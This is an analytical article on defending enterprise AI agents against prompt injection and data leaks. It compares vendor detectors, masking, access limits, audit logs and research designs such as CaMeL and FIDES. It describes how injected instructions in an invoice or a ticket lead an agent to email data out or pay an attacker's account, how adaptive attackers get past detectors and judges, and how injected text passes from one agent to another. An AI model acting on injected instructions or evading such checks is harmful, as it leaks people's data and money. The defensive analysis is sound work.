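Prompt Shields has a feature called spotlighting, which tries to help language models distinguish instructions from data, since they have no built-in boundary between the two. It converts a document into base-64, a standard way of writing any data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols, before the model sees it. The model can still decode the text, but the unusual form marks it as less trustworthy than the operator's instructions. Spotlighting is in preview and off by default. It makes documents longer, which raises the cost and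 can push a large file past the model's input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its replies, which can confuse users.

Spotlighting treats every document the same way, whereas a detector tries to decide which ones are malicious. Spotlighting therefore raises no false alarms, but it also gives no warning when it fails.

### Classifiers and judges

Most of these detectors are classifiers, which are models trained on many examples of attacks and ordinary text to assign new text to one group or the other. They are usually much smaller than the model that does the agent's work, and they are fast and need little enough computing power to run on every request. In 2024, for example, ProtectAI published one adapted from DeBERTa, a compact language model. Classifiers learn about attacks only from their training examples and have no information about the company's business,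 so they can't distinguish a process where a request to pay into a new bank account is normal from one where it is alarming.

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text along with instructions for assessing it. UiPath introduced one, called LLM as Judge, as a preview on 7 September 2026. In its *September 2026* release notes, UiPath presents it as filling a gap left by guardrails that detect only a fixed category. An administrator can write in plain language what the judge should look for, such as any request to change a supplier's bank details. Each check requires another model call, which UiPath charges for on top of the agent's own usage.

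The judge has to read the attacker's text, and it is a language model with no firm boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can therefore put instructions for the judge in the invoice. UiPath lets administrators apply the central injection guardrail to the judge's calls, so a classifier can check what the judge reads. This helps if the classifier recognises the attack, but the judge is less necessary for attacks the classifier can recognise.

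ServiceNow combines both methods in Now Assist Guardian. MdKamranA, a ServiceNow employee, explains in *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian* that a classifier called Virtue TextGuard scans incoming text first. If it flags something, a larger model, GPT OSS 120B, checks the flag against the original text and the classifier's scores. The larger model overrides the classifier only on clear evidence of a mistake.

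This order saves money and time because the expensive model runs only on flagged text. The judge, GPT OSS 120B, can remove false alarms, but it can't catch an injection that TextGuard misses, because that text never reaches it. The whole system can therefore catch no more attacks than TextGuard does, and it catches slightly fewer if the judge sometimes dismisses a real one.

ServiceNow runs this pair only when it is itself the guardrail provider. By default, agents whose models run on Azure use Microsoft's detector, and those whose models run on Amazon's cloud use Amazon's. Customers can change the provider and set the threshold to low, medium or high. Like UiPath's numbers, these names are easy to misread, because "high" catches only the most obvious attacks and "low" flags the most text. Guardian can either log the text it flags or both block and log it.

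MdKamranA also describes an exclusion list, which lets each Now Assist service leave irrelevant text out of the check. This reduces false alarms, according to the post, but the detector would miss any instructions an attacker wrote into an excluded field. The post does not list the excluded fields.

A planned Guardian feature would check a message's claims as well as read its text. If a message claims that a manager has approved a $10,000 reimbursement, Guardian would look for the approval in the workflow system and block the request if it found none. The message's wording, however convincing, wouldn't affect the result. The same kind of lookup would work equally well for checking a supplier's bank account.

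### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the agent's own model on tasks in which a document contains a planted instruction, so that it learns to ignore the instruction and finish the original task. A more drastic version, Jatmo, fine-tunes a model for a single task, which makes it less likely to follow any other kind of instruction. That suits a program that only summarises invoices, but not an agent that has to read different documents and choose between tools.

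Resistance of this kind applies to every document the model reads, however the text arrives, so it avoids the uncertainty about scopes in UiPath's documentation. A resistant model may also ignore an injected instruction that a classifier has missed. But resistance produces no score and has no threshold. If the model follows the instruction, the model itself raises no alert, and the company sees only an ordinary tool call.

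The training also doesn't remove the underlying weakness. An attacker can still write an invoice in an operator's tone, so David C's advice to treat the model as confusable applies even to models that do well in tests.

The buyer of an automation product gets whatever resistance to injection the chosen model has. UiPath offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and by default an administrator can allow or forbid each provider. A setting called "auto allow new models" makes new versions available automatically, and turning it off locks in the current selection. A company that has tested an agent against injection with one model would have to repeat the tests before switching to another. Amazon Web Services recommends rerunning such tests after every release or configuration change, because behaviour can shift when the model or the application changes.

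### A thousand false alarms for nine or ten catches

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The figures that follow are illustrative and don't describe any vendor's product.

If 10 of the 100,000 documents a company receives contain injected instructions, a detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks will typically catch 9 or 10 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary documents, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Someone who checks the flagged documents will then find an attack in fewer than 1 in 100 of them.

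The consequences depend on what the guardrail does when it flags something. If it only logs the detection, no payments are delayed, but the 9 or 10 attacks proceed unless the model resists them. If it blocks, about 1,000 legitimate suppliers wait for their money. If it escalates and a person takes three minutes to review each case, the company spends about 50 hours on false alarms.

The company could raise the threshold or add a judge, as ServiceNow does. Suppose a higher threshold cuts detection to 70 per cent and false alarms to 0.1 per cent. Alternatively, suppose the company keeps the original threshold and adds a judge that correctly dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 2 per cent of the true alarms.

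| Illustrative setting | Attacks caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Higher threshold | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Original threshold plus a judge | 9.3 | 100 | 8.5% |

With these numbers the judge is clearly the better choice, which explains the appeal of ServiceNow's design. But the advantage depends entirely on how well the judge performs, and ServiceNow publishes no rates for either of its two models.

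The calculation counts one check per document, which understates false alarms when an agent processes the documents. UiPath's detector runs before every model call, and an agent may make several calls for one invoice. With five calls per document and an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, about 4.9 per cent of ordinary documents, or roughly 4,900, would trigger at least one alarm. The calls share much of the same text, so they aren't independent and the true number would lie between 1,000 and 4,900. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the vendor states whether it applies to a document, a model call or a whole run.

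If a detector has a 95 per cent chance of catching each attack, independently of the others, its chance of catching ten out of ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Whether this risk is tolerable depends on what the agent can do next. A successful injection is a serious loss if the agent can email the customer database, but only a nuisance if all it can do is draft a summary.

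### Attackers who try again

The 95 per cent in the example depends on attackers using the kinds of attack in the detector's tests. According to MdKamranA, ServiceNow tests Guardian on short attacks, complex attacks and text in eight languages and regional variants, and measures false alarms against production data. These tests are useful for comparing versions of a detector, but less useful for predicting what a determined attacker will achieve, because the test examples don't change in response to the detector.

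An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries a version of his text and rewrites it based on the result. The idea comes from earlier research on image classifiers, in which defences that looked strong against known attacks failed against new ones designed to defeat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applies it to language models and finds that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The title refers to the attacker's ability to study a defence for as long as he likes after the vendor releases it.

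Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts benefits from repetition. If the detector misses 5 per cent of attempts at random, he has a better than even chance of getting one past it within 14 attempts, and a 90 per cent chance within 45. Sending 45 invoices takes almost no effort. Real attempts, however, are not independent of each other. Sending the same text 45 times would probably produce the same result each time, and an attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts than these figures suggest.

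How easily an attacker can learn what gets past the detector depends on the agent. When Guardian blocks a message in a chat, the user sees a standard error, so an attacker knows to try different wording. Someone who emails invoices to a company gets no such message and may wait weeks to see whether a payment arrives. This slows repeated guessing, and the extra alarms might attract attention. But many of these products are on general sale, so an attacker can build a similar agent and practise on it in private, as Zenity did when it copied McKinsey's.

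Published attacks on real products don't show the miss rate either, because researchers report the attempts that worked but seldom how many failed. AppOmni got past ServiceNow's protection, which proves that the detector could miss an attack but doesn't show how often it does. That attack also dates from 2025, and MdKamranA describes continuing changes to the detector. To estimate a miss rate for its own agents, a company would have to commission attackers who know which detector it uses, let them revise their attempts, and count the failures as well as the successes.

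AWS describes its guardrails as potentially "highly effective" against injection and considers the filter for prompt attacks essential, but it advises customers not to rely on prompts and guardrails alone. It also recommends using ordinary code to strip unnecessary or unusual characters from text before a model reads it, because attackers use them to disguise instructions. This would remove some hidden text from the $18,400 invoice, but not a plainly written sentence asking for payment into a new account.

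## How do the products keep sensitive data from leaking?

When a detector misses an injected instruction, the agent can leak only the data it can read, and only by a route open to it. The products therefore also protect the data directly by masking personal details, binding model providers by contract, and limiting what an agent may read and where it may send data. Vendors call all of these controls data protection, but each one keeps data from a particular recipient and may not keep it from others.

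In the invented invoice case, the company's supplier list could reach three kinds of recipient:

| Recipient | How the list gets there | Controls aimed at this recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | Each model call contains the text the agent has gathered so far | Masking, contracts on retention and training, a choice of where the model runs |
| An employee without access to the list | An agent with wider rights reads it for her, or she finds it in a log | Access limits on records and logs |
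| An outside attacker | The agent emails it, or displays an answer that loads an image from his site | Limits on outbound addresses, checks on what tools send, access limits on records |

A promise from the model provider does not stop an outside attacker who plants instructions in an invoice. Masking hides some of the names and addresses the attacker wants, so its effect is harder to judge.

### UiPath's masking, step by step

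PII masking replaces personally identifiable information with placeholders before text reaches a model. UiPath does this in its AI Trust Layer, which *About AI Trust Layer* describes as a shared control point for all traffic to language models. UiPath's *PII masking* explains the process in four steps, with the example "Call John Doe at 123-456-7890."

1. Detection: a Microsoft Azure service reads the sentence and recognises a name and a phone number.
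2. Replacement: UiPath swaps each one for a placeholder, which gives "Call person_1 at phone_1."
3. Model call: the model receives only this version, and its reply uses the same placeholders.
4. Restoration: UiPath puts the real values back, so the output reads "Calling John Doe at 123-456-7890."

The placeholders keep enough meaning for the model to work with, since "person_1" is clearly a person who can be called. UiPath calls the last step rehydration.

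The model provider never receives the name or the number, but Microsoft does, because its service has to read the original text to find them. UiPath says no customer data is stored during this processing. The December entry in UiPath's *Automation Cloud release notes* (2025) adds that masking "now explicitly disables" Azure's temporary data retention, which suggests that customers had relied on a default until then. UiPath's *Governance and security for the agentic enterprise* claims that personal information "never needs to leave your control", which is too strong for a customer whose unmasked text goes to UiPath's cloud and then to Microsoft's detector.

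### What masking misses

Masking is off by default. An administrator has to switch it on separately for agents and for UiPath's GenAI activities (workflow steps that call a language model), then choose which types of information to mask. The options include names, postal addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, bank and card numbers, and identity numbers from the United States, the United Kingdom and four Nordic countries, but not identity numbers from Germany or France.

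Coverage also varies by language. UiPath lists Polish as a supported language for detecting names, but not for phone numbers. In an invoice in Polish, masking could hide a contact's name but leave their phone number visible.

Much of what a company considers secret isn't personal data. The list has no entry for company names, amounts or contract terms, so even with every available type switched on, the model provider could still receive the supplier's name, the price and the purchase order from the $18,400 invoice.

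The detector gives each possible match a confidence score, and UiPath masks only matches that score above a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the administrator changes it. If an unusual surname scores 0.45, it goes to the model unmasked. With a lower threshold, UiPath would mask the surname, but it would also replace more ordinary words with placeholders, leaving the model with less information.

UiPath also limits each tenant to 200 model requests containing PII per minute, and returns an error for any further requests until the minute is over. If an agent makes five such requests for each invoice, the company can process at most 40 invoices a minute, so a month-end batch of 2,000 would take at least 50 minutes.

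Masking for agents covers text and the files that agents download while running, including PDFs and images. Coverage elsewhere is narrower. UiPath lists only three GenAI activities that support masking, and its *About PII masking* says that masking does not cover attachments in Test Manager, its software-testing product.

### Why a missing licence stops the agent

Masking requires certain licensing plans. If a company enables it without one, its agents fail, which UiPath says is intentional. Engineers call this failing closed, and it makes sense here because employees will notice that an agent has stopped. If the agent kept running, it would send real names to the model provider, and the administrator might never realise that they weren't masked.

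UiPath previously handled this differently. When masking became generally available on 22 September 2025, the September entry in UiPath's *Automation Cloud release notes* (2025) said that customers who had used the preview on plans that no longer included masking would still see their policies. UiPath would stop applying those policies, however, and text would appear unmasked in the logs "regardless of what the policy states". An administrator who checked only the policy screen would therefore have thought that masking was still active.

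In December 2025, agents without the right licence still skipped UiPath's separate guardrail for detecting personal data and carried on. If the licence lapsed at a company using both controls, the agents that used masking could therefore stop while the others kept running without the personal-data check.

### Does the real data return before a tool runs?

Suppose the company has turned masking on, and the hidden text in the invoice instructs the agent to email the supplier list to an outside address. The agent reads the list with a tool, and before the next model call UiPath replaces the contacts' names and email addresses with placeholders such as "person_1" and "email_1". The model follows the instruction and calls the email tool with the placeholders in the message body. The attacker receives the real names and addresses if UiPath restores them before the tool runs, but receives the placeholders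 if UiPath restores the values only in the agent's final answer.

UiPath's masking guide says that masked values are restored after the model returns a response. It does not mention tool calls, but a tool call is itself a model response, containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Read literally, the guide therefore puts restoration before the tool runs. A practical reason to expect this order is that an agent searching a database for "email_1" would find nothing. If values were not restored first, masking would prevent agents from doing much of their work, yet UiPath supports masking for autonomous agents and says that restoration serves "downstream systems".

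LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, describes a now-deprecated masking function in *piiRedactionMiddleware*. In its example, the model requests a social security number lookup using only a marker in place of the number, and the lookup tool receives the real number. LangChain says the function provides "model provider isolation only" and warns that personal data may remain in tool arguments, logs and the agent's final output.

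A post on IBM Community (2026) describes the same sequence for a bank transfer. The software intercepts the outgoing tool request, looks up the placeholder in a short-lived vault and swaps in the real account number. The post says the real data "never left your infrastructure", which is true if the tool calls the company's own payment system but not if it sends email.

UiPath therefore most likely restores real values before a tool runs, though its guide doesn't confirm it. A customer can check this by giving an agent an invented contact and asking it to email the details to a test mailbox.

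If restoration comes first, masking may hide a warning sign. The attacker's email address is also personal information, so the model may receive it as "email_2" and be unable to see that it belongs to an unfamiliar domain. UiPath would then restore the address, and the email would go to the attacker. But masking would help against an attacker who asks the model to disguise the data, for example by writing every name backwards to get past a filter. The model would write the placeholders backwards instead, and the software would not recognise or restore them.

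A platform doesn't have to restore the original values for every tool. *Access Original PII Data*, a how-to guide from the agent vendor Kore.ai, describes a platform that keeps original values in a vault and sends them to a backend system only if someone has explicitly configured it to. In principle, a company could then release an account number to its payment system but withhold it from email. A company can also remove the data permanently. UiPath's *PII Filtering* describes a workflow activity that redacts personal and health information from a text. If a workflow redacts a document before handing it to an agent, the agent can't leak the missing details, but it also can't use them to look anything up.

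### Why Salesforce turned masking off for its agents

Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer also masks sensitive data. In an example from Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking*, the name Jim becomes "Person_0". According to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, the system looks for patterns, such as the digits of a social security number, and uses labels that identify sensitive fields in a customer's database. With these labels, it can mask values that don't look personal and that UiPath's list of types would miss, such as a credit grade.

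But Salesforce has disabled masking for Agentforce. It says masking slowed the agents and interfered with how they plan and act, and that many customers reported less accurate responses. For example, an agent needs a customer's details to find similar accounts, and masking may have removed them. Masking still works for Salesforce features that draft a reply or summarise a record.

Salesforce's training page *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* says that masking is "currently disabled for agents". Two other accounts give a different impression. Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, an article on AI agent security for the German technology site heise, describes the Trust Layer as removing personal data before text goes to outside models. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* recommends masking to reduce the danger from indirect prompt injection. Salesforce is the better authority on its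 own product, so an Agentforce customer who followed PromptArmor's advice would be relying on a control that does not apply to its agents.

Salesforce's decision probably weakened customers' protection against outside attackers only slightly, since masking systems restore the real values anyway. It did more to expose their data to the model provider, which now receives it as written.

Salesforce relies on contracts instead. Its zero-retention agreements forbid the major model providers from keeping customer data or training on it. UiPath has similar agreements with the providers it integrates, and it announced a ban on training as early as 2023. If a provider keeps no customer data, a later breach can't expose any. But customers can't directly check that a provider has deleted their text, whereas masking stops the values it catches from reaching the provider. A company that connects its own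 model subscription to UiPath should also read that subscription's terms, since UiPath's agreements may not cover it.

Salesforce also announced plans to run Anthropic's Claude models inside its own network, using Amazon's Bedrock service, so that customer data would not leave what it calls its trust boundary. This reduces the number of outside companies that handle the text, but it doesn't stop an agent from emailing the text to an attacker. The encryption that both vendors use doesn't stop that either, because the agent works with the decrypted text.

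### Where an agent may send data

Restrictions on outbound addresses are meant to stop data from reaching an attacker. Salesforce began enforcing its list, Trusted URLs, for Agentforce after ForcedLeak. An administrator adds each outside web address that an agent may include in its answers. PromptArmor advises against wildcard entries, which permit every address under a domain, for any site that hosts material from its users, because an attacker could open an account there and receive data. PromptArmor also advises blocking images from a listed site unless the agent needs to display them, which closes the route ForcedLeak used.

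A list like this needs maintenance, as the expired domain in ForcedLeak showed. It also covers only web addresses. PipeLeak sent records out by email, so a company needs a separate rule for each tool that can send data out.

Microsoft uses the term data loss prevention for two different controls. Its Purview software inspects messages and files for sensitive content, such as card numbers. Data policies for Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio, control which connectors (links to services such as SharePoint or Outlook) an agent may combine. An administrator sorts connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups, and an agent can't use business and non-business connectors together. This could stop an agent from copying customer records to a social network. It would not have stopped ShareLeak in a company that grouped SharePoint with Outlook, as most companies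 that use both for work probably would.

Masking acts on text going to the model, not on what a tool sends out, so UiPath's comparison of masking to data loss prevention is misleading. UiPath's tool guardrails are a closer match. A developer can write rules about a tool's inputs, such as the recipient's address, and a guardrail acts only when all its rules are met. A single guardrail with one rule for outside addresses and another for attachments would therefore stop only outside emails that have attachments. To stop every outside email and every email with an attachment, the developer needs two guardrails.

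A rule limiting whom an agent may email is hard to write when the agent deals with suppliers, since it can't do its job if it may email only colleagues. The company could permit the suppliers' addresses it has on file, but that wouldn't stop data from going to an attacker who has broken into a supplier's mailbox, because that address is already on the list.

In that case the company has to check what the message contains. UiPath's guardrail for personal data can examine what an agent passes to a tool, and can block the call or escalate it to a person. Blocking every message that contains a name would stop most ordinary correspondence, so it is better to block data that never belongs in an email to a supplier, such as card or social security numbers. A list of company names and prices would still get through. If the company also uses masking, it should test the two together, because a check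 that ran before the real values were restored would find only placeholders.

### What an agent may read

Access limits help prevent leaks to all three recipients, because an agent can't pass on a record it can't open. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. In UiPath, each agent has an identity and inherits permissions by folder and role from the system that also governs people and robots. UiPath says an agent can't use a system or tool unless someone has explicitly granted it permission.

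Salesforce's rules can be finer, applying to objects, records and fields, according to Atlan's *Agentforce data governance*. An invoice agent could, for example, have access to supplier records but not employee records, only to suppliers in one country, and to a supplier's bank account but not the notes from price negotiations. An Agentforce agent's rights also depend on its type and on whether its user has logged in. Atlan points out that Salesforce's rules don't cover data outside Salesforce. It has an interest in saying so because it sells tools for governing data across several platforms, but the point is correct, and an agent connected to a separate accounting system needs limits there too.

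These limits work only if they match the right person's permissions. In the ServiceNow attack, the agent acted with an administrator's rights. If it had been able to open only the records that the ticket's author could open, it could not have copied the confidential ticket for her.

Limits by role also leave an agent with more access than each task requires. An agent that processes invoices from 4,000 suppliers needs all 4,000 records over a month, but only one for each invoice. A tool that fetches one record at a time doesn't solve this, because the agent can call it repeatedly, as Tenable's travel agent did. Limiting access by case would protect the data better. For example, the workflow could look up the supplier named on the invoice and give the agent only that record, with no tool for fetching others. A successful injection could then expose one supplier's details instead of the whole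 list.

### Audit logs keep a copy

After a suspected leak, investigators want to know what the agent read, which tools it called and what the model replied. UiPath's audit log can store the full text of each prompt and response. UiPath's *Test Cloud admin guide* warns that this text may include personal and health information. An employee who can't open the supplier records might be able to read them in the log, so access to the log needs to be restricted as tightly as access to the records.

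UiPath keeps entries visible for 60 days. Customers can export them for 90 days on the Enterprise Standard plan and 180 days on Enterprise Advanced, and UiPath archives them for two or three years. Long retention is useful because leaks often become known late. Capsule found ShareLeak in November 2025 and published it the following April. A UiPath customer who learned of a similar flaw after the same delay could still export the November entries on the Advanced plan, but not on the Standard plan.

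Limits on exports can hinder an investigation. A customer can export prompts and responses only four times a month. UiPath also removes the end of any prompt or response longer than 32,767 characters, roughly ten pages. It marks the cut, but if an agent's prompt contains several long documents, the injected instruction may be in the missing part.

Copies of sensitive text also exist outside the log. In February 2026, UiPath announced a preview feature that streams agents' activity, including prompts, responses and tool calls, to outside monitoring software. This helps a security team spot unusual behaviour, but the monitoring software then holds the same text under its own access rules and retention periods.

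A company can reduce the exposure by masking sensitive data before it reaches the model. The log then shows the masked text, so an administrator can confirm that masking worked, and an investigator can still read an injected instruction. But the placeholders may hide whose data the agent sent and to which address. The investigator would then need other records, such as the mailbox's sent messages, to find out which customers to notify.

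The company can also stop saving prompts and responses. The log then still records each call's time, product and model, but shows "Blocked by policy" in place of the text. Nobody, including UiPath, can recover that text later. This is reasonable for an agent that summarises medical notes and has no tool for sending anything, but if an agent reads outsiders' documents and can send email, investigators would be missing the evidence they most need. UiPath lets administrators set the policy separately for each tenant, group or user.

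In November 2025, UiPath saved prompts and responses unless an administrator turned saving off. According to release notes dated 31 October 2026, UiPath now saves them under new policies only if an administrator turns saving on, while existing policies keep their current setting. The new default is better for privacy, but a company that creates a policy without checking this setting will have no saved prompts or responses to examine if one of its agents leaks data.

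## Why is the action given to a deterministic robot?

Masking, address lists and access limits restrict what a misled agent can read or send. UiPath also recommends keeping the agent away from the transaction itself. In the arrangement Daniel Dines described to VentureBeat in 2025, the agent makes a recommendation, a person approves it, and only a robot carries out the transaction.

Dines said companies can't let language models run on their own because the models are nondeterministic. Transactions change the underlying systems and "should be 100% reliable", which in his view only conventional automation can offer. He also said customers worry about the "unlimited agency" of agents. He acknowledged that agents may become more reliable, and that companies could then gradually hand them some actions. UiPath adds that robots suit compliance work, which needs a full record of what happened.

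These claims about reliability, security and auditability need separate arguments. A robot can send $18,400 to a thief's account without a technical error and leave a perfect record of the payment, which makes it reliable and auditable but not secure.

### Ten steps at 95 per cent

Suppose processing an invoice takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Out of 1,000 invoices, about 400 would contain at least one mistake. At 99 per cent per step, the agent would process about 90 per cent of invoices correctly. To get 99 per cent of invoices right, it would need to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

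The agent could instead do only the two steps that need judgment, reading the invoice and matching its wording to the purchase order, while a robot that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time on each step does the other eight. The chance of a correct result then rises to 0.95² × 0.999⁸, or about 90 per cent, and nearly all the remaining errors come from the agent's two steps. This is a large improvement but still well short of Dines's 100 per cent, because a robot that receives the wrong amount will enter it.

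The 60 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic for a real agent. Errors tend to cluster, since an agent that misreads the supplier's name will probably get several later steps wrong on the same invoice without affecting other invoices. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. Accuracy at each step rises as models improve, so this part of Dines's argument gets weaker with time.

Robots also fail more visibly than agents. In SiliconANGLE's *From RPA to agentic AI, enterprises push automation's next frontier* (2025), which covers an event UiPath sponsored, UiPath's deputy chief financial officer, Hitesh Ramani, says that a probabilistic technology always produces an outcome. A robot with no rule for a case stops and somebody notices, whereas an agent will usually find something to do, as in OpenAI's example of the lapsing subscription, and a wrong action can look like a right one.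 UiPath's *Agentic automation* describes this as a trade-off between reliability and autonomy, and calls the middle ground UiPath wants to sell "controlled agency".

### What an auditor can rerun

An auditor asking why a company made a payment can start with the robot's record of which workflow version ran, what inputs it received and which steps it took. She can then run the same version on the same inputs in a test system and get the same result. She can also try inputs that have never occurred, such as two copies of one invoice. An agent's trace shows the text it read and the tools it called, but a second run may take different steps, so one good run is weaker evidence that the next will be good.

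The robot's log helps investigators after a loss, however, but it doesn't prevent one, and it may not show the cause. For the fraudulent invoice, it might accurately record that an account number arrived from the agent, that its format was valid and that the payment went through. To learn where the agent got the number, the auditor would need the PDF and the agent's prompts, which the company may have chosen not to save.

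### A predictable model can still be fooled

Removing the nondeterminism that Dines complains about would not make a model safe. Developers can already remove much of it by making the model pick the most probable next token every time. But if hidden text in an invoice misleads such a model once, the same text will mislead it on every run. This predictability also helps the attacker, who can practise on his own copy of the agent and expect the same result from the real one.

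Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes a deterministic model in its proof of what the design protects. The proof still needs a separate check before every tool call, because an attacker can make even a deterministic model consistently give the answer the attacker wants.

A robot's security comes from two other properties: a developer fixes its possible actions before the invoice arrives, and ordinary code can check the values it receives. Neither uses a language model, so rewording the invoice does not help an attacker.

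### Three robots and one false account number

In the $18,400 case, the agent reads the PDF, follows the hidden text and recommends paying the attacker's account. If a busy manager approves, the outcome depends on the robot's design.

One robot takes the supplier, amount and account number from the recommendation. It checks that the account number has the right length and check digits, and pays. The attacker's account is real, so its number passes. The robot has worked as its developer intended, and it will do the same with the next false invoice.

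A robot with stricter checks uses the purchase order to find the supplier's record and compares the account number there with the one it received. The numbers differ, so it stops and hands the case to a person.

A third robot takes the account number from the supplier's record. The agent passes on only the invoice's reference and a recommendation to pay or not, so an attacker has no account field to falsify. But if the supplier really has changed banks, this robot sends the money to the old account without detecting the change, whereas the comparing robot would have stopped. A company could combine the two by paying only the account on file and stopping whenever the invoice shows a different one.

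Both safer robots rely on the supplier's record, so the company has to protect it. If the same agent can call another robot that updates bank details, the attacker can send one document to change the record and a second to collect the money. The robot should also look up the supplier from the purchase order, not from a name the agent chooses, because a dishonest supplier could get the agent to name him as the payee.

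Dines's arrangement covers only the actions a company moves to robots, so it does not protect the supplier list if the agent still has a general email tool.

### Choosing from a list, or planning ahead

Researchers have worked on the same separation for assistants that handle email, calendars and bank accounts. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so their designs limit what the agent can do.

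In the simplest design, action selection, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results, so text in them can't mislead it. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct her to the password settings. A misleading request can still make the model choose the wrong action, but it can do no more harm than the worst action on the list. The third robot in the invoice example applies this idea, since the agent can only recommend paying the real supplier or not paying.

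Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten case studies but don't measure how many tasks their designs complete. Costa and colleagues tested a looser version of these designs, in which the model picks the tools it needs at the start and the system disables the rest. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and attacks hidden in the data. Of these attacks, 152 succeeded against an unprotected agent running GPT-4o, and limiting the tools cut this to 20. Some attacks probably still succeed because they need only a tool that the legitimate task also needs, such as a false invoice in a task that involves paying bills.

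With plan-then-execute, the model writes a complete list of steps before it reads any outside data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan is to read the calendar and then email John Doe. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan has already fixed both. It can still change what the email says. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter form in which software checks the finished plan against fixed rules before anything runs.

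In the invoice example, a fixed plan would keep the agent from emailing the supplier list, since no step in the plan sends it. But if the plan is to pay the account shown on the invoice, an attacker who changes the account number would still get the $18,400.

An agent that plans without reading tool results also completes far fewer tasks. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that could pass tool results from one step to the next but could not read them. No injection succeeded, even without further rules. Averaged over the four settings, the agent completed about 46 per cent of tasks, against 84 per cent for the unprotected agent.

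Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a partial workaround for batches of documents. If an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder, a separate model without tools reads each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can still make the model count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files.

### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, lets a model read the documents without giving that model any power. It develops an idea Willison published in 2023, and would handle the invoice like this:

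1. A privileged model receives the clerk's request and a description of each tool, and writes a short computer program. It never sees the PDF.
2. The program opens the PDF and gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This second model extracts the reference, total and account number.
3. The software running the program records that these values came from an untrusted document.
4. Before the payment tool runs, the software checks the values against the company's policy, which might require the account number to come from the supplier's record.

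*SPA* (2026) explains that outside text can't change the program because the model that wrote the program never sees the values. Computer scientists call this control-flow integrity. Text in the invoice may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. They switched off the policies in step 4, so the results reflect only the fixed program. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn against reading much into GPT-5.5's score, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence, and human attackers in large contests have beaten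 every leading model included.

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened when a tool's result showed that another step was needed and the program had no branch for it. Stronger models write programs that cover more of these cases, so the reduction should keep shrinking.

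In the attacks that still succeeded, one protected agent passed text to another. In one demonstration with three agents, all using CaMeL, a coordinating agent requested a list of job applicants from a database agent and instructed a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator put the summary, which contained an attacker's sentence, inside its instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In AppOmni's similar attack on ServiceNow, text from one ticket became a task for a more powerful agent.

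The repair, multi-CaMeL, separates every request between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's planner gets only the instructions, and the software blocks any request whose instructions contain anything from a tool. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it, but the task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A company using Maestro to coordinate several agents can apply the same principle by passing named fields, such as an invoice number, between agents instead of prose.

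*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against attacks that a program rewrote after each failure. On a small model, one detector stopped every fixed attack but let through 28 per cent of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two lighter systems, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. Progent limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace that value to the user. Several of the same researchers designed ROPE, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

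### FIDES: labels on every piece of data

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' own design, attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Anything that draws on an untrusted source counts as untrusted.

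Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. In the invoice case, one rule could forbid emailing the supplier list to anyone outside the accounts department, which would stop the leak. Another could forbid any payment the agent decides on after reading untrusted text, which would stop the fraud. This second rule would also stop legitimate payments, unless the agent can get what it needs from the invoice without reading it.

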